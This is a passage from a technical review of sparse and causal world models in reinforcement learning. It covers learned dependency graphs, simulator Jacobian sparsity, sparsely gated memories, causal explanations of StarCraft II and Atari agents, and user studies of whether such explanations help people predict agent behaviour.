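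The thesis also measured how sparse the learned graphs were. A turn requires 82 edges, one from each token to itself. A move forward requires 84, because the agent's cell and the cell in front must exchange information. Most of the learned graphs had more edges than required. The distribution peaked at around 84 edges overall and around 90 for forward moves, with a tail beyond 120. A stronger penalty brought more graphs down to 82 edges and helped when data were very scarce. But accuracy then levelled off at about 85 per cent, even with data from 16 mazes, where the other models were close to perfect. Like the L1 penalty on a global graph, a stronger penalty on attention seems to remove some edges that the model needs.

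Ebersberger did not train an agent, and neither did Lei and colleagues or Baumgartner and colleagues. It is therefore not yet known whether a penalty on local edges helps an agent plan or earn more reward. The thesis describes testing in a complete reinforcement-learning system as perhaps the most critical next step.

### Reading a graph that keeps changing

Local graphs are most useful for explaining a single event. Some of the clearest examples are the model's prediction errors in the Delft thesis. In one, the agent moved forward and vanished from the predicted maze. The graph shows that the agent's old cell had received the information that the next cell was free, so the model removed the agent from it, but the next cell had received no information about the agent. In another, an edge led from the agent's cell to an unrelated cell, and a second agent appeared there. A global graph could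 not locate either fault, because its edges are the same for every prediction.

General rules are harder to read from local graphs. A hundred frames of Pong give a hundred graphs, and none of them shows when the ball affects a paddle or a paddle affects the ball. The network that computes the queries and keys determines this. CauseOccam's edge count leaves out the complexity of the encoder and the predictors, and SPARTAN's edge penalty also leaves out the complexity of deciding which edges exist, so a model could have very few edges at every moment and still choose them by an incomprehensible rule.

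In a small game like Pong, a person can work out the rule by comparing frames. The ball always affects the paddles, a paddle affects the ball on contact, and the ball affects the score when it crosses the left or right boundary. These three statements are more useful than a global graph or a hundred local ones, but a person has to write them. The list would be much longer for traffic, with 50 vehicles and a changing set of objects. Distance alone would not summarize SPARTAN's graphs adequately either, because they sometimes include vehicles far ahead and omit close ones in the opposite lane.

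A missing edge can also need explaining. If two balls narrowly miss each other, the correct local graph has no edge between them, since a tiny change in the position of one would not affect the other. To find out what would have happened if the first ball had been a little further to the left, a person needs the graph for that different state. The model can produce it, but the person has to think to request it.

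Lei and colleagues call SPARTAN "highly interpretable" because its graphs are sparse and mostly correct. They did not test whether people who see the graphs can predict what the model will do next. Correct graphs do not guarantee that people can do this when the edges change from one moment to the next.

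## Whether simulated robots have sparse dynamics

Researchers have tested many of these methods, including SPARTAN, in environments with known and fairly sparse rules. The standard robot benchmarks were not designed with sparsity in mind, so Pandaram and colleagues checked whether eight tasks from these benchmarks are sparse. They did not have to learn a graph, because the simulator contains the true dynamics.

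### Reading edges off the simulator

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simple simulated robots, in the version that MuJoCo Playground runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. A robot's state is a list of positions, joint angles and velocities. The simulator's step function takes this state and an action and returns the next state. It is differentiable, so a program can calculate how much each output changes when one input changes very slightly:

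J_ij = ∂(next s_i) / ∂s_j.

The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian, and a second Jacobian covers the actions. If the graph has no edge from j to i, then J_ij is zero in every state. But a zero in one state doesn't rule out an edge. If next s = s², for example, the derivative is zero at s = 0, although the next s depends on s. Only an entry that is zero in every possible state rules out the edge, and no finite sample covers every state. The number of entries that stay at zero throughout the data is therefore an upper bound on the number of missing edges.

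Pandaram and colleagues treat a derivative as zero if its magnitude is below 10⁻¹², to allow for rounding. This standard is very strict, because even an influence of one part in a billion counts. Causal Dynamics Learning, by contrast, drops an edge that barely improves prediction.

For each task, Pandaram and colleagues collected data by recording a million steps from the best of several trained agents, with some randomness in its actions. The agents balanced a pole almost perfectly but were much worse at running, with average rewards of 352 and 328 out of a possible 1,000 in the two running tasks. More varied data could only lower the count of constant zeros, since new states can only reveal more edges.

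### Nearly complete global graphs

| Task | State variables | Possible edges between them | Entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartpoleBalance | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| BallInCup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| FingerSpin | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| FingerTurnEasy | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| ReacherHard | 4 | 16 | 3 (18.8%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 256 | 30 (11.7%) |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.2%) |
| WalkerRun | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.2%) |

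Of the 1,072 entries, 67 (about 6 per cent) were always zero. No entry for an action was always zero, so every motor affects every variable at some point. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that global sparsity is rare and unlikely to be a generally useful assumption.

The few missing edges follow a simple pattern. CheetahRun has 17, one fewer than its number of variables, as expected if the robot's horizontal position affected only its own next value. The ground is the same everywhere, so how far the robot has run makes no difference to its legs. The same explanation fits WalkerRun, and also the swimmer if both of its horizontal coordinates behave this way, since 2 × 15 = 30. In ReacherHard, a two-jointed arm, the three missing edges all belong to one variable, probably the shoulder angle. A reader could therefore learn one useful fact about these robots from a global graph, but almost nothing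 about how their parts interact.

The remaining variables are densely connected because a robot's parts are joined, so a force on one part accelerates the others. Volodin expected six edges between CartPole's four variables, but the simulator has all 16. Some of these edges may matter very little, or only in rare situations, such as when the cart reaches the end of its track.

The theorems about identifying variables also guarantee less when graphs are dense. Under Lachapelle and colleagues' rule, two variables with the same edges may remain mixed. If the explanation for CheetahRun is right, a penalty on global edges could separate the horizontal position from the other 17 variables, but those 17 all have the same parents and children. Even if the theorem's other conditions held, it would not guarantee that a learner could tell a knee angle from a hip angle.

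### Contacts switch edges on and off

The local graphs are much sparser in some tasks. In FingerTurnEasy, a finger with two joints turns a body on a hinge. On average, about 20 of the 36 derivatives between state variables are non-zero. Sixteen are never zero for long enough to register, 17 are zero about 85 per cent of the time, and three are zero about 40 per cent of the time. This pattern suggests that four variables describe the finger and two describe the body, and that the two groups affect each other only about 15 per cent of the time. In one sequence of frames shown by Pandaram and colleagues, half of all the derivatives are zero while the body spins freely, and none are zero while the finger pushes it.

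Similarly, in BallInCup, where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, more entries are zero when the string is slack than when it is taut or the ball is in the cup. In CheetahRun, the share of zeros changes with the robot's gait. Across the tasks, this share tends to take a few typical values, presumably one for each kind of contact. ReacherHard is an exception because its entries never switch between zero and non-zero.

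The switches are also fairly rare. Many entries stay zero or non-zero for several steps before they change. The set of active edges therefore tends to persist and then change abruptly, for example when two things touch.

An ordinary neural network does not reproduce these zeros. Pandaram and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to predict the next state. They counted its derivatives as zero below 10⁻⁶, a much looser limit, but still found far fewer zeros than in the simulator. Training the network on the true derivatives as well increased the number significantly, but left it several orders of magnitude too low. An L1 penalty on the derivatives also produced more zeros, but made the predictions worse. A smooth network without switches cannot easily make an influence exactly zero, so the result is stronger evidence about this type of network than about masks or SPARTAN's on-off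 attention.

### GateL0RD: a memory that seldom changes

Some researchers design models whose internal state changes only rarely. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2021) starts from the idea that many hidden facts, such as whether a key is in the agent's pocket, stay the same for long periods. Its model, GateL0RD, is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as a memory.

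Standard recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, control their memories with gates that can be nearly closed but never completely. If a gate that mixes in new content is stuck at 0.01, only 37 per cent of the original value is left after 100 steps. GateL0RD uses a gate that can close fully:

gate = max(0, tanh(s)),
new memory = old memory + gate × (proposed value − old memory).

A small network computes s for each memory feature from the current input and the old memory, and training adds some noise to it. Whenever s is zero or negative, the feature keeps exactly its old value. Training minimises

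prediction error + λ × (number of open gates).

The number of open gates changes in jumps, so gradient descent uses the slope of a straight line instead. The part of the network that makes predictions receives both the current input and the memory, so the memory only has to store what the input does not show.

In a billiards simulation, the network received the position of a single ball and had to infer its velocity. With the penalty λ set to 0.01, about two of the eight memory features changed during a sequence. In the examples that Gumbsch and colleagues show, these features changed around collisions with the cushions and seemed to represent horizontal and vertical velocity. Predictions were most accurate with a weaker penalty of 0.001, but the memory was then harder to interpret. In one example, the model spread the velocity over three features with this weaker penalty, and over five with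 no penalty.

In another test, an agent walks to a terminal, from which it can steer a robot in another room. The input doesn't directly show whether the agent has control. GateL0RD opened a gate in 98 per cent of the steps at which the agent gained control, and in 9 per cent of the others. In the training data, the agent's movements happened to grow larger over time. When Gumbsch and colleagues tested the models on data without this pattern, GateL0RD's error rose from 0.00015 to 0.0011, while the LSTM's rose from 0.00018 to 0.0173. Versions of GateL0RD with ordinary gates and an L1 or L2 penalty on how far the gates opened did very well on the familiar data but failed on the new data, much like the LSTM, so it seems to matter that GateL0RD's gates can be exactly zero.

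The memory also helped agents act. In a task where a sheep disappears behind a wall and the agent has to place a cage where the sheep will come out, only GateL0RD succeeded more than half the time. In several MiniGrid mazes, agents with GateL0RD in place of an LSTM learned at least as well, and usually faster.

### Variational Sparse Gating: a target rate of change

*Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (Jain, Sujit and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to world models that learn from images. It modifies DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy on sequences generated by its own world model. Each feature of the model's memory has a gate. At each step, the gate either opens, with probability q, and the feature takes a new value, or it stays closed and the feature keeps its old one. The gate is always fully open or fully closed, whereas GateL0RD's can also be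 partly open.

The penalty for each gate is

q log(q / κ) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − κ)),

where κ is a fixed target, 0.3 or 0.4 in the experiments. It is lowest when q equals κ, so it discourages gates that open too seldom as well as those that open too often. The memory has 1,024 features, and with κ = 0.3 the penalty is lowest when about 307 of them change at every step. Compared with the two features that GateL0RD changed in a whole billiards sequence, this is a very mild form of sparsity.

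The main test was BringBackShapes, where an agent has to push five objects into a goal area but sees only its immediate surroundings. Of the objects each agent had seen, the modified agent left 1.4 per cent outside the goal and DreamerV2 left 14.7 per cent. With two randomly moving distractors, the figures were 9.7 and 35.9 per cent. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign of better memory, but the agent also found objects sooner, so it had more time to bring them back.

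On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the modified agent did better than DreamerV2 on four and about as well on seven. Jain and colleagues also tested the agent without the penalty on nine tasks, and it did significantly worse on five. They report that the method's features are not disentangled, so they do not claim that the features are readable.

### Changing variables and changing rules

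The robot measurements only partly support these methods, because the methods limit a different kind of change. GateL0RD and Variational Sparse Gating limit how often a feature changes value, while Pandaram and colleagues measured how often an influence between variables appears or disappears. While a robot runs, its joint angles and velocities change at practically every step, even if the same influences stay active for many steps.

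A memory that seldom changes is therefore a plausible way to store which rules currently apply, such as whether the gripper is holding an object, but a poor way to store the motion itself. Gumbsch and colleagues tested GateL0RD on a simulated robot arm. When they trained it only on sequences of reaching, grasping and lifting, its memory typically changed when the gripper grasped the object. When they trained it on more varied movements, its predictions were slightly worse than those of the other networks with a penalty of 0.001, and slightly better without the penalty. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to the gripper's velocity, which changes continuously and is not part of the input, and they describe the penalty as counterproductive for such systems.

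A model may be able to handle contacts without a memory. If it receives every position and velocity, it can compute from the present state whether two parts are touching, and a local graph like SPARTAN's can change accordingly. A memory helps when the contact is out of view.

Pandaram and colleagues suggest using the average time between switches as a default setting for methods that limit change over time, and tuning sparsity penalties to match the average share of zeros. Both averages come from the simulator's exact derivatives, so a researcher with a real robot, or with only images, would have to estimate them some other way.

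### The same motion in other coordinates

A defender of sparse models can reply that these measurements describe the simulator's variables and not the environment as such. Consider a joint with a spring and strong friction. Let p be its distance from the resting position and v its velocity, with

next p = p + 0.5v,
next v = −0.2p + 0.3v.

Each variable depends on both, so the graph has all four possible edges. Now let an encoder output f₁ = p + v and f₂ = 2p + 5v. Substituting gives

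next f₁ = 0.8f₁,
next f₂ = 0.5f₂.

The same motion now needs only two edges, and no information is lost, because the original variables can be recovered as p = (5f₁ − f₂)/3 and v = (f₂ − 2f₁)/3. A similar change of variables often reduces a linear system with n variables from n² edges to n. A dense graph for joint angles therefore does not prove that a learned representation must be dense. Pandaram and colleagues analysed only the simulator's state, but they mention that regularisation could make a learned representation sparse.

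Actions use up part of the saving, because a motor that changes only the velocity changes both f₁ and f₂.

Contact is a more serious problem. Suppose the joint presses against something soft, which changes the −0.2 in the second equation to −0.5. The features now follow

next f₁ = 0.3f₁ + 0.1f₂,
next f₂ = −2.5f₁ + f₂,

and all four edges are back. In general, two linear rules become diagonal in the same coordinates only if applying them in either order gives the same result. A robot that keeps touching and releasing things has many different rules, and a linear encoder would need to suit all of them at once. A non-linear encoder has more freedom, but the edge count leaves out its complexity.

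Changing coordinates in this way can also make the model harder to interpret. A person can see p and v by watching the joint, but there is no everyday word for twice the position plus five times the velocity. To learn where the joint will be, the reader has to predict both new features and convert them back, which reintroduces the dependence that the graph had removed. Other sparse coordinates are easy to picture. For example, two equal carts joined by a spring are described more simply by their average position and the distance between them, with the matching velocities. Pandaram and colleagues' measurements do not show which kind of coordinates a sparse description of a walking robot would use, or whether such a description exists.

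## Explaining an agent with a causal model, and what readers gain

A learned sparse graph whose variables have everyday names shows how those variables depend on each other, but a person watching the agent usually wants to know why it took a particular action. Researchers explain the action by following the graph's edges forward in time from the action to a reward. A few have also tested whether these explanations help people.

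### From a graph to a chain

Madumal, Miller and colleagues developed this method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) for an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines, or attack. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Puiutta and Veith, lists the nine variables that describe the game: the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and friendly fighting units, the health and location of those units, the enemy's location, and the numbers of units and buildings destroyed.

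Madumal and colleagues drew the graph by hand and attached an action to each edge. For example, the number of fighting units depends on the depots and barracks only when the agent trains a marine. The program learns only the equations, one for each pair of a variable and an action that affects it.

To explain why the agent built a depot, the program follows the edges from that action to the variables that bring rewards. More depots lead to more fighting units, which lead to more destroyed units and buildings. A long chain would overwhelm a reader, so the program reports only its first and last links. It answers "why not?" questions by comparing two chains. In one example, the agent has one depot, while the model's ideal number for choosing barracks is three. When someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the program answers that it built a depot to have more depots, with the goal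 of destroying more units and buildings.

Drawing the graph by hand requires someone who already knows how the game works. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from data instead, although a person still has to supply the variables. It uses a conditional test, much like the one in Causal Dynamics Learning, to decide whether to keep each edge.

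A separate network then predicts each next-step variable from its parents. It gives parent i the weight

exp(k_i · q_j) / (1 + sum over parents m of exp(k_m · q_j)),

where k_i is a list of numbers learned for variable i, and q_j is a list calculated from the action. The action itself receives the remaining weight, so all the weights add up to one. Since nothing in the formula depends on the state, each action has one fixed set of weights. Deleting the parents whose weights are below a threshold gives a smaller graph for each action, much like the one that Madumal and colleagues drew. SPARTAN's edges, by contrast, can change from state to state.

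Pruning by weight has the same weakness as the soft masks that Volodin rejected, so a pruned link is not always a weak influence.

To explain an action, the program uses the model and the agent's policy to simulate the next few steps. It draws the pruned graph for each step, leaving out of the first step any edges into variables that the action cannot affect. It then finds every path from the current state to the rewards of interest, and these paths form the causal chain.

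### Why the agent built supply depots

Build-Marine is a StarCraft II mini-game in which the player has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible, each worth one point. Yu and colleagues describe it with six variables: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and depots, the amount of money, and the time. Their full explanation of one decision to build depots includes these changes:

| When | What changes |
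|---|---|
| At once | depots rise from 7 to 11; money falls from 505 to 330 |
| After two steps | barracks rise from 1 to 3; money rises from 330 to 465 |
| After three steps | barracks rise from 3 to 6 |
| After four steps | marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

The short version mentions only the six marines and the reward.

The links in the chain match the rules of the game. A player needs at least one depot to build barracks, barracks produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent built depots so that it could build barracks and supply marines. But the agent already had seven depots and one barracks, so it did not need another depot to build barracks. It may have needed the supplies, but the chain does not show whether seven depots would have been enough for six marines. The method can also simulate a different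 action and compare the two outcomes, which would answer this question better than the chain alone.

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built a small environment with known rules, four possible actions and five state variables. Some of the variables rise together without affecting one another. The table gives the share of dependencies that each method identified correctly:

| Method | Accuracy |
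|---|---|
| One causal test for all actions, then pruning by weight | 99.3% |
| A separate causal test for each action | 97.0% |
| Pruning by weight, starting from all possible edges | 90.0% |

Weights alone also led to strange explanations in Build-Marine. When the agent built depots, the network gave time a weight of about 0.78. A reader would conclude that there are four depots because the game clock shows 140. In fact, time and depots are correlated because the agent builds more depots as the game goes on. The causal test removed the edge from time to depots.

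The learned graph also lacks an edge from the number of workers to money, even though every player knows that workers affect money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not explored building workers enough for the data to show the effect. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the test found no causes for the craft coming to rest, again because the data contained too few opportunities to detect them. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the policy, but that does not follow, since an agent can aim for something it rarely achieves. The graph does not show whether a missing edge reflects the rules of the game or a lack of data.

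### Equations for Pong and Freeway

A graph shows which variables matter but not how. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a program that tries to recover the equations as well. Unlike most learners, COMET has access to the memory of the emulator that runs an Atari game.

COMET first detects the objects in each image and lists their properties, such as position and size. It then uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to match each property to a memory cell. One result might be

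vertical position of the ball = cell A − 14.

Next, it looks for a formula that predicts how the cell changes:

next value of cell A = cell A + cell B.

Cell B therefore holds the ball's vertical speed, which no single image shows. COMET searches for the rule that updates cell B, and continues until the formulas contain no new cells.

Some of the names come from the object detector, which was made for Atari games and already labels the ball and the paddles. To name the other cells, Dillies and colleagues give the equations to the language model GPT-4o and ask what each cell means. In the example, it correctly identifies cell B as the ball's vertical velocity. This works because the equations connect the unnamed cell to an object that already has a name. Features learned from pixels, as in CauseOccam, have no named objects to start from.

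The data for each game came from one episode of about 8,000 steps, played by a person. In Pong, COMET found the memory cells for the paddles, the scores, and the ball's position and speed. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, it found how the joystick moves the chicken and which counters make some cars move only every third or fourth frame. Dillies and colleagues checked the cells for visible properties against published notes on the games' memory. They checked others by changing their values. For example, setting the cell for the ball's horizontal speed to zero makes the ball move vertically.

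COMET also made mistakes. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle nearly always has the same vertical speed as the ball, and COMET's rule for the paddle used the ball's speed. The real rule compares the positions of the paddle and the ball, but symbolic regression favours simpler formulas. In Freeway, COMET's rules for the cars included a memory cell that always equals −1 during play, although changing this cell does not affect the cars' speed. A preference for simplicity can select the wrong cause when the data lack variety, as in the grid world with the agent that alternates right and up. Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET change memory cells during its search, so that it can test such rules directly.

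The title's "better decisions" remain a goal, because the paper does not train an agent on the extracted models.

### The policy is a separate function

Even a perfect model of Pong would not explain an agent trained to play it. Dillies and colleagues describe a neural agent that reaches the maximum score by estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works as long as the opponent follows the ball. When the opponent's paddle is hidden, the agent moves down and misses the ball. A map of the image regions that influence the agent's choice gives the misleading impression that it is trying to return the ball past the opponent.

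A world model cannot reveal this shortcut, because the agent's behaviour involves two functions:

next state = M(state, action) and action = π(state).

The world model describes the environment M, but explaining why the agent moved down requires knowing about its policy π. In a correct model of Pong, the opponent's paddle depends on the ball, and the player's paddle depends on the action. The model doesn't show that the agent chooses its action based on the opponent's paddle. A reader who knows the rules would expect the agent to follow the ball, and that prediction would fail once the opponent was hidden.

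The causal chains of Yu and colleagues use the policy only to simulate what happens after the action they explain. The chain for the depots would have been the same if a coin toss had selected them and the policy had then taken over. A chain shows what an action leads to, which is the agent's reason only if the policy selected the action for that effect. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful if the same model is used to train the agent. They show that this is practical, since agents trained with their sparse model did almost as well as those trained with dense ones. Such an agent can learn only from effects in the model, but its policy is still a separate function that may rely on shortcuts. Yu and colleagues criticise CauseOccam for giving no insight into the agent's behaviour, but their own method gives only partial insight.

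Madumal and colleagues tested how well their equations predict an agent's next action. Their program guesses that the agent will choose the action with the largest predicted effect on its variable. In a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group trained a small decision tree to imitate the policy directly. The table shows how often each method predicted the agent's action, using the best of three types of equation:

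| Environment | Causal equations | Decision tree for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree was more accurate in every environment, though only slightly in Lunar Lander. The follow-up explanations take the thresholds behind a decision from the tree and the consequences of the action from the causal graph.

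*CausalXRL* leaves actions out of the graph. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. Experts chose the features, which are counts of each type of unit. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how the next change in one would differ if the other had a different value and the rest stayed the same. The graph includes an edge between the two if the middle 95 per cent of these estimates are all above or all below zero. Because the data come from a trained agent, an edge from barracks to ranged units can reflect both a rule of the game and the agent's habit of producing such units. This makes the graph more useful for describing a strategy, but a reader cannot separate the rule from the habit. The method also assumes that the features include everything relevant, but unit counts leave out positions, which can affect both sides' losses in battle.

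### Causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent

The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps is to ask people what the agent will do next. Madumal and colleagues did this with 120 participants, recruited online and divided equally among four conditions. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. In three conditions, participants could also ask why the agent did or did not take a particular action, and they received a written answer with a diagram.

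Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action each time. They earned two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

| What participants received | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Video and the variable each action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Video and causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Video and causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

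The first two groups scored little better than the eight points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time. Participants given the causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given the video alone (p = 0.006) or the simpler explanations (p = 0.034). Scores with the more detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from those in any other condition. Half of the clips called for a causal chain that participants had already seen, and the other half required them to combine several chains. They did slightly worse on the second half.

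Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. The causal explanations scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the simpler ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The rating for understanding was not significantly higher, even though participants given causal explanations made better predictions. Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent to trust it, or that this agent was not a trustworthy player.

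The study shows that people can learn something about an agent's strategy from causal chains. But the graph was drawn by hand, and every group given a causal explanation received both text and a diagram. The results therefore do not show whether the diagram helped, or whether a graph with more edges would have worked less well.

### Adding the action that comes next

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* provides a partial replication. The group first asked 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations they gave referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The group therefore added the future action to its own explanations, such as that the agent trains a marine to make an attack possible.

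Another 90 people then watched agents in three scenarios based on StarCraft II. Each person saw every scenario, with a different kind of explanation each time. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Chain with the future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

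The paper prints both figures for the causal chain in the first scenario. The ordinary causal chain did significantly better than no explanation only in that scenario, and only in one of two statistical tests, so its benefit is less certain than the first study suggested.

Explanations that included the future action were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than ordinary causal chains only in the third, where participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent. Knowing what the agent's current action makes possible is especially useful for that task. The new explanations also drew on the decision tree, so the future action may not account for all of the improvement.

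### Small models are easier to predict but not to correct

None of these studies varied the size of the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Its model, which did not involve an agent, estimated the prices of New York apartments as a weighted sum of either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same across conditions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour could be attributed to how the model was presented.

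In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw the larger model with all eight weights guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Participants would have made more accurate estimates by copying the model, but those given a model with two visible weights did not follow it more closely than those given one with eight hidden weights.

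Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct a serious error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Every group's estimates were too high, but those who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's prediction. The pattern held in a second experiment with 750 people, where prices were one-tenth as high.

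Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A value of 1 means that the person adopted the prediction, and 0 means no change. This measure also showed no significant difference between the model with two visible weights and the one with eight hidden weights, but people who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting errors. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants received a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights was a disadvantage only for participants who did not receive the warning.

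These results come from members of the public and a single pricing model, so they may not apply to an engineer who reads a causal graph. The researchers used the weights to identify which apartments the model would misjudge, which would have been harder with a black box. Still, the results weaken the assumption that people will notice a spurious edge because it is visible. People may need to make their own prediction first, or be warned that the situation is unusual.

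### Who tested readers

Two more recent studies tested explanations of agents on people. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, randomly assigned 70 participants to two groups. Both groups watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small two-dimensional world because an object had been moved, removed or blocked. Both also saw four images from each attempt, and with each image one group saw an additional picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. Participants chose the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of an object and an event.

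Singh and colleagues report that the pictures significantly improved understanding, raised satisfaction and trust, and reduced mental effort. The pictures came from a world model trained to run backwards, predicting the earlier state from the later one and the action. The model is based on DreamerV3 and has no causal graph or penalty on edges. An explanation can therefore help people even if it doesn't come from a sparse model. It also doesn't need named variables, because a person can compare two pictures directly. The researchers deliberately trained the agent to depend on an unchanged layout, so it is less clear how well the method explains agents that adapt.

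The other study is an exploratory one in *CausalXRL*, which criticises the graphs of Madumal and colleagues for adding little in games with many units. For example, an edge from attacking units to the enemy's base shows only what a viewer can already see by watching the attack. Experts used *CausalXRL* to examine an agent in MicroRTS, and their feedback suggests that they found it useful for understanding high-level strategy. This is evidence that experts value such graphs, but the study did not measure whether the graphs improve their predictions.

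The evidence for readability therefore differs widely between the systems:

| Work | Source of the graph or equations | Evidence that people can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | drawn by hand | predictions by 120 people |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | drawn by hand | predictions by 90 people |
| *CausalXRL* | learned, with features chosen by experts | feedback from experts |
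| Yu and colleagues | learned, with given variables | accuracy of the graph and worked examples |
| Dillies and colleagues | learned from the game's memory | checks of the variables and two diagrams |
| SPARTAN | learned, with given objects | accuracy of the graph and example frames |
| CauseOccam | learned from pixels, together with the variables | the author's interpretation of the learned graphs |

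The measured improvements in prediction come from graphs that people drew. For sparse world models with learned graphs, the evidence of readability is accuracy, examples or expert opinion. There appears to be no published experiment in which people predict the same events using a sparse and a dense world model of the same environment.
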